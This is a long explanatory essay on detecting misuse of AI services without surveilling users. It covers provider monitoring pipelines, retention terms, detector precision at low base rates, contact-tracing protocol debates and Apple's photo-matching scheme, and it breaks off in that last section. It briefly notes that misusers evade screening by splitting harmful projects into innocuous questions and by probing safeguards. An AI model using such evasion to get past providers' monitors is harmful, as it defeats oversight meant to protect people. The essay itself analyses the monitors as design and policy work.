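# Detecting misuse of AI services without surveilling every user

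## What AI providers can see, and why rare misuse is hard to find

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft sell access to AI models that run on servers the companies control. Some customers use a chat app, and others connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which sends text to the model and returns its answer. A very small share of this traffic is misuse, meaning use of the service to cause serious harm or deliberately break its rules, such as by building malware, planning violence or running fraud. Providers forbid misuse and look for it by inspecting traffic that comes almost entirely from people doing nothing wrong. Collecting, keeping or reading identifiable content or behaviour of people whom nobody individually suspects is surveillance, whatever the motive.

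Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, had already asked how a company selling ready-made face recognition, speech or translation could notice that a customer was misusing it, for example to watch a whole population. They pointed out that providers already monitor customers for billing. The large cloud companies charge by the request, so they have a record of who called which service, and how often, even without any safety monitoring.

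### The path of a request

When a hospital uses a language model to summarise clinical notes, its software sends a prompt and account credentials to the provider over an encrypted connection. The provider decrypts the message, checks the credentials and passes the text to the model. Encryption protects the notes only in transit. De Mello Barreto (2025) observes in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* that most commercial AI systems process their inputs as unencrypted text. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, classifiers then examine both the prompt and the reply in real time. A classifier is a model that scores a text for a defined kind of harm and flags it above a set score. The reply goes back to the hospital. The model, which Microsoft calls stateless, retains nothing of the exchange, so another part of the service must have made any copy that survives.

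Privacy can be lost at four points on this path. The first is collection, when the provider receives the text and metadata such as the time, network address and size of the request. The text may describe someone who has probably never heard of the provider, like the patient in the notes. Javadi and colleagues added two less obvious kinds of data: by-products of processing, such as the numerical encoding of a face, and data that the provider derives from the rest, such as a profile of a customer's normal usage.

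Storing a conversation also reduces the user's privacy, because the copy can leak, a court can demand it, and later managers can find new uses for it. The user loses more privacy if staff read the conversation, which they can do only if it was stored.

De Mello Barreto explains that in the United States, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act lets providers give content to the police under legal process, or without it in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. A separate statute requires providers to report any child sexual abuse material they detect, but not to search for it. Anthropic sent 15,079 such reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026.

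### An ordinary pipeline

Microsoft documents its abuse monitoring for OpenAI's models on Azure in more detail than most providers, and its design is fairly typical. Classifiers first score prompts and replies by category of harm and severity. A stage that Microsoft calls abuse pattern capture then checks each customer's traffic for the frequency and severity of harmful content and for signs of intent. Repeated jailbreaks, or attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, raise the score.

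A high score leads to review. By default, Microsoft sends a sample of the customer's prompts and replies to another AI model, which confirms or rejects the finding, and the monitoring system stores nothing from this step. If that model is not confident enough, Microsoft employees may read the text. They work from secured workstations, need a team manager's approval for access, and look up individual requests by their identifiers. For services in the European Economic Area, these employees are located there. Microsoft then emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can end the customer's access.

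Human review needs a stored copy, which Microsoft keeps in the customer's region, separated by customer. How long Microsoft keeps it is less clear. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Simon (2025) noted that Microsoft had deleted a sentence about storing all prompts and generated content for up to 30 days from its privacy page. A Microsoft moderator replied that the 30-day period still applied, but Microsoft's current documentation describes the store without giving a retention period.

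Microsoft lets customers with very sensitive data apply for modified abuse monitoring. If approved, their text is neither stored for review nor read by staff, although automated checks may still run while each request is processed. Applicants must be managed by a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and some advanced models have stricter criteria. Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. If the automated checks find signs of severe abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to turn human review back on, and a customer that refuses may lose access.

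### Thirty days, zero days and the exceptions

Providers usually keep logs for 30 days. By default, OpenAI writes abuse-monitoring logs for all API use and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or it is necessary to protect against harm. The logs can contain prompts, replies and classifier results. Anthropic used to promise API customers deletion within 30 days. Under its current terms, *API and data retention*, it keeps no conversation content by default, except for its most capable models, for which 30-day retention has been compulsory since June 2026.

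Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts or replies after answering a request. OpenAI and Anthropic grant it only by approval and with exceptions. OpenAI retains images that a classifier marks as possible child abuse material so that staff can check them. It may also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Even under ZDR, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep the text of conversations they flag for up to two years. According to Anthropic's 2025 help page *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the limit for the classifier scores of flagged chats was seven years.

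"Zero" retention therefore applies only to text that no classifier flags. One wrong flag can cause an innocent customer's text to be kept for two years, so the accuracy of the classifiers affects customers' privacy.

### Three approaches

Screening is an automatic check of a single request or reply as it passes. It involves collecting the text, but doesn't require storing it or having a person read it. Someone who splits a harmful project into innocuous questions may never send a message that deserves a flag. Catching that person takes cross-session monitoring, which automatically analyzes many requests together, over time or across accounts, and therefore requires some stored record.

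Aggregate analysis studies patterns across many users and aims not to reveal any one of them. A provider might learn that a new kind of romance scam is spreading on its service without learning who is running it. Some versions add differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect a published result. Aggregate analysis is good at finding kinds of misuse for which nobody has yet built a classifier, but it is designed to hide who each person is, so it is poor at stopping a particular person.

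Unlike a contract, which restricts only what a provider promises to do, cryptography and sealed hardware restrict what it is able to see. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Homomorphic encryption, a more ambitious technique, allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout. De Mello Barreto worries that such methods would put all conversations, including those involving misuse, beyond the provider's reach. Designs that try to avoid this run a monitor inside the sealed area and release only a safety signal, such as a category and a severity, without the underlying text.

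### The arithmetic of rare events

Three numbers describe a detector. Recall is the share of real misuse that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real misuse, which is what matters to whoever has to act on a flag. Unlike the other two, precision depends heavily on how common misuse is.

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are serious misuse, and runs a detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector flags 90 of the 100 real cases. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 innocent conversations, about 10,000 of them. Precision is 90 out of 10,090, or about 0.9%. In general, if b is the share of conversations that are misuse (the base rate), r the recall and f the false positive rate:

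precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

With b at one in 100,000, the innocent term is far larger than the other, so even perfect recall would raise precision only to about 1%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million, roughly a hundredth of a rate that already seems very low.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this effect in detectors that look for AI agents under an attacker's control. One scored 0.879 on AUROC, a standard measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With attacks at 2% of cases and the threshold set to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. With attacks at 0.1% of cases, only 0.4% of its alerts were correct, and misuse in the worked example is a hundred times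 rarer than 0.1%. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases and 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. On a commercial AI service, the hard negatives would include requests from security researchers, toxicologists and crime novelists, who would receive far more than their share of the false flags.

One remedy is to run a second check on whatever the detector flags. If that check has 95% recall, a 1% false positive rate, and errors independent of the detector's, about 86 real cases and 100 innocent ones remain, which raises precision to 46%.

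It is optimistic to assume that the two checks make independent errors. The second check reads the same text, usually with a similar model, and the 10,000 innocent conversations that reach it are the ones that already looked like misuse to the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against a third by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Detecting misuse is very different from answering exam questions, so the 60% figure does not carry over, but the two checks' errors probably still overlap more than chance would predict. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) adds that methods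 of estimating error without labelled answers typically assume independence and fail when models share mistakes. A provider could therefore overrate its second check unless people label a sample by hand. If that check wrongly flagged 20% of the innocent conversations it received instead of 1%, 2,000 would remain instead of 100.

| Arrangement | Real cases flagged per day | Innocent cases flagged per day | Precision |
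|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| With an independent second check | about 86 | 100 | 46% |
| With a second check that wrongly passes on 20% of what it receives | about 86 | 2,000 | 4% |

### Why flags lead to kept text

Even in the favourable case, more than half of the 186 remaining flags are on innocent people. The score can't show which ones, so someone will want to read the conversations, which is possible only if the provider has kept them. Often one conversation is not enough. A request for code that scans a network could come from an administrator or an intruder, and a reviewer would have to look at the account's earlier activity to tell which. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues for looking across interactions because harmful intent often becomes clear only when several are seen together, and because bad actors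 probe safeguards repeatedly or coordinate between accounts. The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* notes that this requires storing and processing very large volumes of query logs, and that skilled attackers may still blend in with normal traffic.

Fairness to people accused of misuse is another reason to keep some records, because a company that has deleted everything is badly placed to find out that it banned the wrong person. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Those bans cover every kind of rule-breaking, including use from unsupported regions, so they are little guide to serious misuse.

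More records do not always mean better evidence, though. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, models a system that checks each person against 1,000 attributes and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute. The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10^35, but the chance of matching any 15 of the 1,000 is about 0.0226%, or about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people. Doubling the attributes to 2,000 with the same threshold raises the false alert rate to about 8%, or more than 80,000 people. A provider would raise the threshold, but would then miss more real cases. Pollanen's attributes are simpler than a classifier's reading of a conversation, but a system that adds up weak signals over a long history runs the same risk.

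### Choices in the design of a monitor

How much a monitor intrudes on privacy depends on a few choices, which Javadi, Norval and colleagues (2021) describe in *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*. A monitor can use metadata or content, examine one tenant (a single customer of the service) or compare many, and keep records temporarily or permanently. It can search for known traits of misuse or try to discover unusual behaviour that nobody specified beforehand. In their trials, the researchers clustered face encodings to estimate how many different people a customer was analysing, a possible sign of surveillance. They also clustered customers' usage patterns to find unusual customers.

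Azure's pipeline examines content from a single customer and, according to the moderator, keeps only temporary records. Changing any of these settings involves a tradeoff. Metadata exposes much less than content, but a phishing email and a wedding invitation can be the same length and arrive at the same hour. A monitor confined to one account cannot detect an operation spread over twenty, and a log that expires after a month doesn't help catch someone who works slowly.

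European data protection law also makes monitoring difficult, as Javadi and colleagues described in 2020. A provider that monitors for its own purposes probably counts as a data controller, with all the legal duties that entails. It cannot tell whether a text contains specially protected data, such as health information, without processing the text. The only legal basis for processing such data is likely to be the explicit consent of the people concerned, but the provider cannot identify those people without processing the text. The one solution Javadi and colleagues saw was a law that expressly required monitoring, with adequate safeguards, which could supply the legal basis.

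## Contact-tracing apps: a central database or matching on the phone

In the spring of 2020, European governments wanted phone apps that would warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Such an app needs some record of who met whom, and nearly everyone in it is healthy. Engineers disagreed about where to keep the record. One group wanted a central server to work out who was at risk, with legal limits on the people who ran it. The other wanted each phone to work out its owner's risk, so that whoever ran the server would hold almost no data.

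### Codes over Bluetooth

In ordinary contact tracing, health officials interview a patient and warn the people the patient has been near. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020), the white paper of the DP-3T project, argued that this could not keep up with Covid-19 because interviews take many trained staff and patients cannot name the strangers who sat near them on a train. Warnings had to go out fast because about half of all transmission came in the two or three days before symptoms.

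Both kinds of app used Bluetooth, the short-range radio in nearly every smartphone. A phone with the app broadcasts a random-looking code that changes every few minutes. It also stores the codes it receives from other phones, along with the signal strength, which is a rough guide to distance. The app does not need the phone's location. Users who test positive choose whether to upload anything, and in most designs they need authorisation from a doctor or health authority. The EFF (Electronic Frontier Foundation), a digital rights group, considered this much central control necessary because trolls could otherwise flood the system with fake reports.

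In a centralized system, the patient uploads the codes their phone has received, while in a decentralized system, the patient uploads the codes it has sent.

### Matching on the server

On 1 April 2020 a consortium called PEPP-PT (Pan-European Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing) announced itself as an umbrella for several designs. The centralized designs were NTK, meant for Germany, and ROBERT, by the French institute Inria and Germany's Fraunhofer AISEC. France launched StopCovid, which was based on ROBERT, on 2 June 2020. Singapore's TraceTogether, Australia's COVIDSafe and Britain's first NHS app also relied on a central server.

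Morio, Esiyok and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems*, describe how ROBERT works:

1. The phone registers. The server gives it a permanent identifier and keeps an encryption key for it.
2. The server makes batches of short-lived codes, each of which it can later trace back to the permanent identifier, and sends them to the phone.
3. The phone broadcasts these codes and stores those it hears.
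4. A user who tests positive receives a one-off authorisation code and uploads every code the phone heard during the contagious period.
5. The server decrypts the uploaded codes. It now has the permanent identifiers of the phones that were near the patient's, and it updates the risk score of each.
6. Every phone regularly asks the server whether its own score has passed the threshold, and receives a yes or a no.

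NTK's server also stored users' phone numbers so that it could send the alert itself.

Troncoso and colleagues pointed out that anyone with the central server's keys could link a code picked up anywhere to one particular phone, and so follow that phone through past and future recordings. The server could also use patients' uploads to build a map of who met whom, including people who never fell ill but met someone who did. The map would show pseudonyms, but someone who knows part of a person's social circle can often work out which pseudonym is theirs. ROBERT's designers tried to prevent this by having phones send the codes they had heard one at a time over an anonymous channel. DP-3T's members replied that the server could still rebuild the map.

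### Matching on the phone

DP-3T published three versions of its protocol. The simplest works like this:

1. The phone picks a random secret, the seed, and replaces it every day with a hash of the day before's: SKₜ = H(SKₜ₋₁). A hash is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, so Tuesday's seed yields Wednesday's but not Monday's.
2. From the day's seed the phone computes that day's codes: EphID₁ ‖ … ‖ EphIDₙ = PRG(PRF(SKₜ, "broadcast key")). PRF and PRG are standard functions that stretch a secret into a long run of random-looking bytes. If each code lasts 15 minutes, n is 96.
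3. The phone broadcasts the codes in random order. It stores each code it hears, with the signal strength and the day.
4. A user who tests positive uploads one seed, for the first contagious day, and the date. The phone then starts again from a fresh random seed, so that nobody can follow the patient afterwards.
5. The server publishes the seed. Every phone downloads it, regenerates the patient's codes and looks for them among the codes it heard on the same days.
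6. If it finds enough of them, at close enough range, the phone alerts its owner. The server never learns that there was a match.

A seed and its date take 34 bytes, so in a country with 10,000 new cases a day each phone would download about 340 kilobytes daily. Healthy users' codes never reach the server. A patient's upload could still reveal the diagnosis to someone watching the network, so every phone sends dummy uploads.

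Apple and Google announced a very similar system in April 2020 and built it into their phone operating systems. Their version generates a new random key each day instead of deriving it from the previous day's key. Each country writes its own app and connects it to its health authority. Germany's Corona-Warn-App uses this system.

| | Centralized (ROBERT) | Decentralized (DP-3T, Apple and Google) |
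|---|---|---|
| A patient uploads | Codes the phone heard | The keys behind the codes the phone sent |
| Exposure worked out by | The server | Each phone |
| Someone who controls the server can learn | Which phones were near a patient's, and which phone sent any given code | The keys of people who reported a positive test |
| A stranger with a Bluetooth receiver can learn | Little, without a separate dummy account for each target | Whether a person whose code they recorded later reported a positive test |

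### Vaudenay's case against the decentralized designs

Serge Vaudenay is a cryptographer at EPFL in Lausanne, one of the two universities where DP-3T began. In *Analysis of DP3T* (8 April 2020), he warned that the protocol could expose the sick. A month later, in *Centralized or Decentralized?* (2020), he compared the two approaches and concluded that neither protected privacy acceptably. He argued that centralized systems put every user's anonymity at risk, above all from a malicious authority, while decentralized systems put the anonymity of people who test positive at risk from anybody.

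The second danger comes from publishing patients' keys. Suppose a hotel puts a Bluetooth receiver on its front desk and saves each guest's code with their name at check-in. It could later download the public list of keys, regenerate the codes and learn which guests caught Covid-19. A shop could do the same with discount cards, and a paparazzo with a good antenna. Someone had already built a working demonstration that linked codes to video footage. Nobody can detect this, because the eavesdropper only listens and downloads the same list as everyone else.

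To identify an infected guest in a centralized system, the hotel would need a dummy account that had met only that guest, and would have to wait for the account to receive an alert. ROBERT shuts down an account after one alert, so a hundred dummy accounts can expose at most a hundred patients. The server can also make accounts hard to create.

Vaudenay also worried about people with power over a phone's owner, such as the police, an employer or a jealous spouse. ROBERT's phones erase each code after sending it, but DP-3T's phones keep their keys for two weeks in case the owner needs to report an infection, so the phone can hold evidence against its owner. If a Bluetooth sensor had picked up a burglar's code, police could search suspects' phones for a match.

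Vaudenay's last argument was that people who care strongly about privacy would be more willing to install a decentralized app but less willing to report that they were ill, because reporting exposes them to strangers. Assuming that users act rationally, Vaudenay expected centralized systems to collect more reports from these people, but offered no data to support this prediction.

### What DP-3T's designers answered

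Troncoso and colleagues accepted that a technically skilled user could sometimes work out who was infected, but saw this as inherent in any system that warns contacts. For example, someone who has met only one person all week and then gets an alert knows who was infected. The researchers conceded that centralized designs make this harder by hiding when and how often a contact took place.

They also proposed two fixes. In a second version of the protocol, the server publishes hashed codes in a compact filter instead of seeds, so that an eavesdropper can't link one patient's movements. Patients can also leave out any hours they don't want to share. This version uses more bandwidth. The other fix splits each code into pieces spread over several broadcasts. They calculated that a phone within five metres would almost always collect enough pieces in five minutes, while an ordinary eavesdropper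 16 metres away would succeed less than 1% of the time. This fix would probably require changes to Bluetooth chips, and it does little against a receiver at a hotel desk, where the guest stands still long enough for it to collect the pieces.

The two sides agreed on more of the facts than their tone suggested. Vaudenay accepted that a leak of a central server's key would be a disaster, though one that is hard to bring about, and that decentralized systems clearly protect users better against tracking. They still disagreed about whether to fear the state or the neighbours more, and Vaudenay said that ranking the two could only be subjective. The difference in scale seems to me to favour DP-3T, because one stolen central key exposes everyone, while a snooping neighbour has to be near the victims.

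### Cheating with false alerts

A system that sends people into quarantine also needs protection from malicious users. The *ROBERT* proposal gave this as a main reason for using a server, arguing that fully decentralized designs have serious problems with such users. Vaudenay agreed that a server can count and audit in ways that individual phones can't.

Morio and colleagues tested the deployed systems with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for every possible attack. They found 27 attack patterns, and ROBERT came out worse than DP-3T and Germany's app. If a group of pranksters pool their phones' data and one of them tests positive, DP-3T's strictest authorisation scheme lets them alert only the people who met that one person. Germany's app lets them alert the contacts of whichever member met the most people. ROBERT lets them alert everyone who met any of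 them, because the patient uploads a list of the codes their phone received and can add codes received by the others' phones. Dennis Jackson, a co-author, had also helped to design DP-3T, but the models are public and the proofs are machine-checked.

A server could catch cheats by refusing suspiciously long lists. Vaudenay noted that ROBERT's server can't easily do this, because phones protect patients' contacts by sending the codes separately, which hides how many came from the same patient.

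### Apple and Google decide

DP-3T's members left PEPP-PT in April and campaigned against centralized designs. On 19 April scientists published the *Joint Statement on Contact Tracing* (2020), which DP-3T says more than 300 people from over 25 countries signed. It warned of "mission creep", the drift of a system towards new uses, and urged governments to reject any design that could reconstruct a map of who had met whom. It set out four principles:

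- Apps should serve only to contain Covid-19 and be incapable of collecting more than that requires.
- Their protocols and code should be open to public analysis.
- Designers should choose the most privacy-preserving option unless they can justify another.
- Use should be voluntary, and operators should delete all data after the crisis.

Vaudenay complained that none of the four mentions decentralization, yet campaigners presented the letter as an endorsement of it. The French privacy regulator had approved the plan for a ROBERT app.

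The phones' technical limits probably mattered more than the letter. Apple's ordinary Bluetooth interface restricts what an app can do in the background, where a tracing app runs most of the time. The new Apple and Google interface removed that obstacle, but only for apps that matched on the phone. The joint statement reported that some backers of centralized systems were pressing the companies to open up their systems, and the companies refused.

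Germany dropped its centralized plan in late April, and Britain did the same in June. The British government said its first app had detected about 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones in a trial on the Isle of Wight. The app it launched nationally in September used the Apple and Google system. France kept its centralized protocol, ROBERT. *Deploying Decentralized, Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2022 more than 40 apps, with at least 90 million downloads, used the Apple and Google system.

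In that retrospective, DP-3T's designers are uneasy about how they won, because two companies had decided which tracing apps the world could have and how they would work. The first version of the interface gave apps only summaries of the codes they had received and could not add up a day's exposure. The Swiss, Spanish, Portuguese and Estonian apps had to work around this, which delayed some alerts by up to eight hours. Owners of older iPhones waited six months for support. DP-3T had asked both companies to let outsiders audit their code.

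### Did the apps work?

The best evidence comes from England and Wales, where the app matched contacts on the phone. *The Epidemiological Impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant et al., 2021) estimates how many infections the app prevented between its launch on 24 September 2020 and the end of that year. About 28% of the population used it. The paper's first method multiplies five numbers, which are listed in *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app*, a later application of the method: the notifications sent, the share of notified people who are infected, the share of onward transmission that perfect quarantine could still prevent, how well people actually quarantine, and the number of later cases that each infection would have led to.

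The app sent about 1.7 million notifications, and about 6% of the people who received one later tested positive, a rate similar to that of manual tracing. The app therefore warned roughly 100,000 infected people. The model estimated that this averted 284,000 cases (range 108,000 to 450,000), so much of the benefit comes from the model's last term, the chains of later infections, which nobody can observe. The second method compared neighbouring areas with similar populations but different uptake, and estimated 594,000 cases averted (95% confidence interval 317,000 to 914,000). This figure could be too high, because people in areas with more uptake may also be more careful in other ways.

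Kendall and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, estimated that the app averted a million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospital cases (20,000 to 60,000) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000) over its whole first year. The ranges come from varying the assumptions, mainly about how much people reduced their contacts after an alert. Even at the low end, the effect was substantial, although the app's operators could not see who had met whom.

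Australia's COVIDSafe did much worse. Quartz's *The West is stuck between two kinds of digital contact tracing* reported in May 2020 that the app's central server belonged to the government and held users' names, postcodes and age ranges. The *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness* of tracing apps in the Western Pacific reports that, compared with manual tracing for all adult cases in New South Wales from May to November 2020, COVIDSafe had a recall of 15% and a precision of 39%. It found 17 close contacts that manual tracers had missed, or 0.07% of the total, and checking its results took up tracers' time.

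The New South Wales result doesn't prove that central matching works badly. The state had few cases and thorough manual tracing, which left an app little to add, and only 22% of the patients used it. Norway's first app also gathered contact data centrally, and *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing* (Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues, 2021) measured its technical efficacy at 80%. The researchers estimated that manual tracing could not have identified at least 11% of the close contacts the app found. They could measure this directly because they had data on millions of contacts between 12.5% of Norway's adults. Amnesty International had ranked the same app among the most dangerous for privacy.

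The privacy protection in DP-3T's apps kept the designers from quickly collecting statistics to show that the apps worked, and it did not win the public's trust either. Most people could not check the privacy promise and found it hard to believe that any app on their phone wasn't collecting data.

### TraceTogether and the police

Singapore's government had told users of TraceTogether that it would use their data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations under the general code of criminal procedure. Another minister said the police had already done so in a murder case. The next month, parliament passed a law limiting police use to seven kinds of serious crime.

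In the 2020 white paper, Troncoso and colleagues had named law enforcement among those who could use a central server's keys to identify people from their codes. The police could lawfully ask for the data because it existed and an older law overrode the privacy notice. A DP-3T server would have had only patients' random keys to hand over. Vaudenay's burglary example still applies, though, since police could search the phones themselves.

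### Where the comparison with AI misuse fails

An exposure app gives its owner information the owner wants, whereas a misuse detector reports its user to someone else, and the users it most needs to report want it to fail. DP-3T's white paper expressly ruled out using the system to catch patients who broke quarantine, because catching a few irresponsible people "does not justify the loss of privacy for the majority of users". Providers of AI services can't make that choice so easily when those few users may be building malware or planning violence.

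An AI company that copied DP-3T would send every customer a list of misuse patterns, and a program on the customer's computer would compare their prompts with the list without reporting the result. An honest customer might welcome the warning, but a fraudster would delete the program or study the list to find wording that avoids a match. Many business customers write their own software to connect to the model, so the provider has no program on their machines to do the matching.

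Vaudenay described a mild form of cheating in contact tracing. A selfish user of a decentralized system could modify the app to broadcast junk codes and still receive every alert. In a centralized system, the same user would have to broadcast genuine codes to get any alerts. Whoever controls a device can cheat a check that runs on it, but a server can deter cheating by withholding something the user wants. An AI provider already has that power because the model runs on its servers.

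Matching on the user's side would protect privacy less for AI services than for contact tracing. Records of contacts could stay on the phone because nobody else needed them. A prompt has to reach the provider to get an answer, so the provider sees the text even if the customer's computer checked it first.

Matching is also harder for AI misuse than for contact tracing. A contact-tracing app only has to check whether two Bluetooth codes are identical, but no list of forbidden strings covers every way to ask for help with a fraud. Known images of child abuse are easier to list, and Apple later tried to match those on the phone.

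Errors also do more harm in misuse detection. A false alert from the NHS app meant some days at home, while a false accusation of misuse can lead to a lost account or a police visit. Six in every hundred people the app alerted tested positive, compared with a precision of under 1% in the earlier worked example. Criminals also look for gaps in detection, whereas a virus does not choose its route to avoid people with the app, so a tracing app that misses most contacts still helps with the rest.

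AI customers that fear stolen passwords or a rogue employee resemble the app's users, because they want to hear about misuse of their own accounts. This is part of the case for customer-held logs.

### What carries over

DP-3T was designed so that nobody could force its server to reveal more than its purpose required, because the server would not have the data. Singapore relied on a promise about how its data would be used, but another law overrode that promise. If an AI provider stores conversations to find misuse, it can face the same demands for them, whatever its privacy policy says about their purpose. Technical limits are stronger than legal ones here but harder to arrange, because a provider looking for misuse doesn't know in advance which conversations it will need.

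An AI provider can still limit what it collects. The DP-3T team chose not to collect location data or data for epidemiologists, though the latter would have been useful, and its phones and server deleted everything after 14 days. ROBERT collected more, but it sent each phone only a yes or no answer. A safety signal similarly limits what an AI monitor outputs. The drawback is that a provider that keeps very little will struggle to show how much misuse it catches. The Norwegian and DP-3T teams faced the same trade-off and made opposite choices. Troncoso and colleagues recommended in 2022 that designers build in privacy-preserving measurements from the start, but admitted that this is hard.

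The power of the platform's owner is the part of the contact-tracing debate that applies most directly to AI services. In *Contact Tracing by Giant Data Collectors*, Boutet, Castelluccia and colleagues (2020) saw threats to privacy, sovereignty and national security in Apple and Google's role. The elected governments of Germany and Britain had chosen one design but ended up with another because the two companies controlled the phones. Apple and Google used that control to limit what governments could collect. In AI services, the same company usually owns the model, writes the rules, runs the monitor and decides which customers may opt out of it. A customer who objects to the monitoring can ask the provider for an exemption, move to another company, or run a model on its own machines, where nobody monitors its use.

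## Apple's plan to match photos against known abuse images

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child sexual abuse images before uploading them to iCloud Photos, its online photo store. The comparison would run on the phone, as in a decentralized contact-tracing app. But while a tracing app told only its owner about a match, Apple's result would be hidden from the phone and revealed to Apple once an account had about 30 matches.

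Other companies already searched customers' pictures on their own servers. According to *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), providers usually compare uploads with a list of known images and report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. US law doesn't require companies to scan, but those that do must report what they find.

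### Fingerprints for pictures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. An ordinary hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so anyone could evade a list of known hashes by resizing a picture. A perceptual hash stays the same or nearly the same for pictures that look alike, even after resizing or re-encoding. NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM), passes the picture through a neural network. Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) explains that NeuralHash then keeps a single bit for each of the many resulting measurements.

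Apple (2021) stressed in its *Security Threat Model Review* that NeuralHash could only detect whether two images were versions of the same picture. It was not a classifier. Apple had not trained it on abuse images, and it could not recognise a new one.

Apple could not compile the list of hashes itself, because NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally hold the images. Apple planned to take hashes from child safety organisations and keep only those that at least two organisations under different governments had supplied. Every user worldwide would receive the same encrypted list as part of the operating system.

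### Matching without learning the result

Private set intersection lets two parties who each hold a list find the entries they share without revealing the rest. Decentralized Thoughts' *The private set intersection (PSI) protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system* (2021) describes Apple's variant as a threshold version, which reveals the overlap only when it is large enough. The matching relies on numbers that are easy to raise to a power and infeasible to bring back down:

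1. Apple picks a secret number a. For each known image with hash x, it puts P = H(x)ᵃ on the list, where H is a public function that turns a hash into a suitable number. This is called blinding. Apple also publishes L = Gᵃ for a public number G.
2. For a photo with hash y, the phone looks up the row of the list that belongs to y and finds some P there. Rows without a known image hold random filler. The phone doesn't know a, so it can't tell whether P came from y.
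3. The phone picks two random numbers, b and c, and computes Q = H(y)ᵇ · Gᶜ and S = Pᵇ · Lᶜ.
4. It locks a "safety voucher" with a key made from S and uploads the voucher and Q along with the photo.
5. Apple computes Qᵃ = H(y)ᵃᵇ · Gᵃᶜ. If the photo is on the list, then P = H(y)ᵃ, so S has the same value and Apple can open the voucher. Otherwise S is a different number, which Apple can't work out, and the voucher stays shut.

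Every uploaded photo gets a voucher, so the existence of one proves nothing.

### Why a few matches reveal nothing

An opened voucher contains a low-resolution copy of the photo, still encrypted with a key the phone made for the whole account, and one share of that key. The share is made with threshold secret sharing, which splits a secret so that a set number of shares is enough to recover it and fewer shares reveal nothing about it.

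Suppose the secret is 7 and the threshold is three. The phone makes the secret the constant term of a polynomial whose other coefficients are random, such as f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x². Each share is one point on the curve: f(1) = 12, f(2) = 21, f(3) = 34. Three points determine a quadratic, and the secret is 3×12 − 3×21 + 34 = 7. The first two points alone also fit 5 + 6x + x² and 9 + 3x², so the secret could be 5 or 9 instead. Whole numbers still leak some information, because every whole-number quadratic through those two points has an odd secret. Real systems avoid this by keeping only the remainders after dividing by a large prime. Exactly one quadratic then fits the two shares for each possible secret, so two shares give no information about which is right. Apple's scheme worked the same way, with a polynomial that took about 30 points to determine.

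The server could still have counted how many vouchers opened. To prevent this, each phone would occasionally replace a real voucher with a synthetic one full of noise, which looked like a match until the account crossed the threshold.

Once an account's matches exceeded the threshold, Apple's server could open the matching vouchers but no others. It would run a different perceptual hash on the low-resolution copies, and an employee would then review them. If they were abuse images, Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

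### Thirty matches in 20,000 photos

Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with NCMEC's hashes and found three false matches. It found none among about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography. To be safe, it assumed a false-match rate of one in a million, about 33 times the rate it had measured on the ordinary photos, and set the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any one account would stay below one in a trillion.

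If false matches are independent of each other, the chance of exactly k of them is very nearly e^(−λ) · λᵏ / k!, where λ is the expected number: the photos in the library times the false match rate. For a library of 20,000 photos:

| False match rate | Expected false matches | Chance of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 million (measured) | 0.0006 | about 1 in 10¹²⁹ |
| 1 in a million (assumed) | 0.02 | about 4 in 10⁸⁴ |
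| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | about 6 in 10²⁵ |
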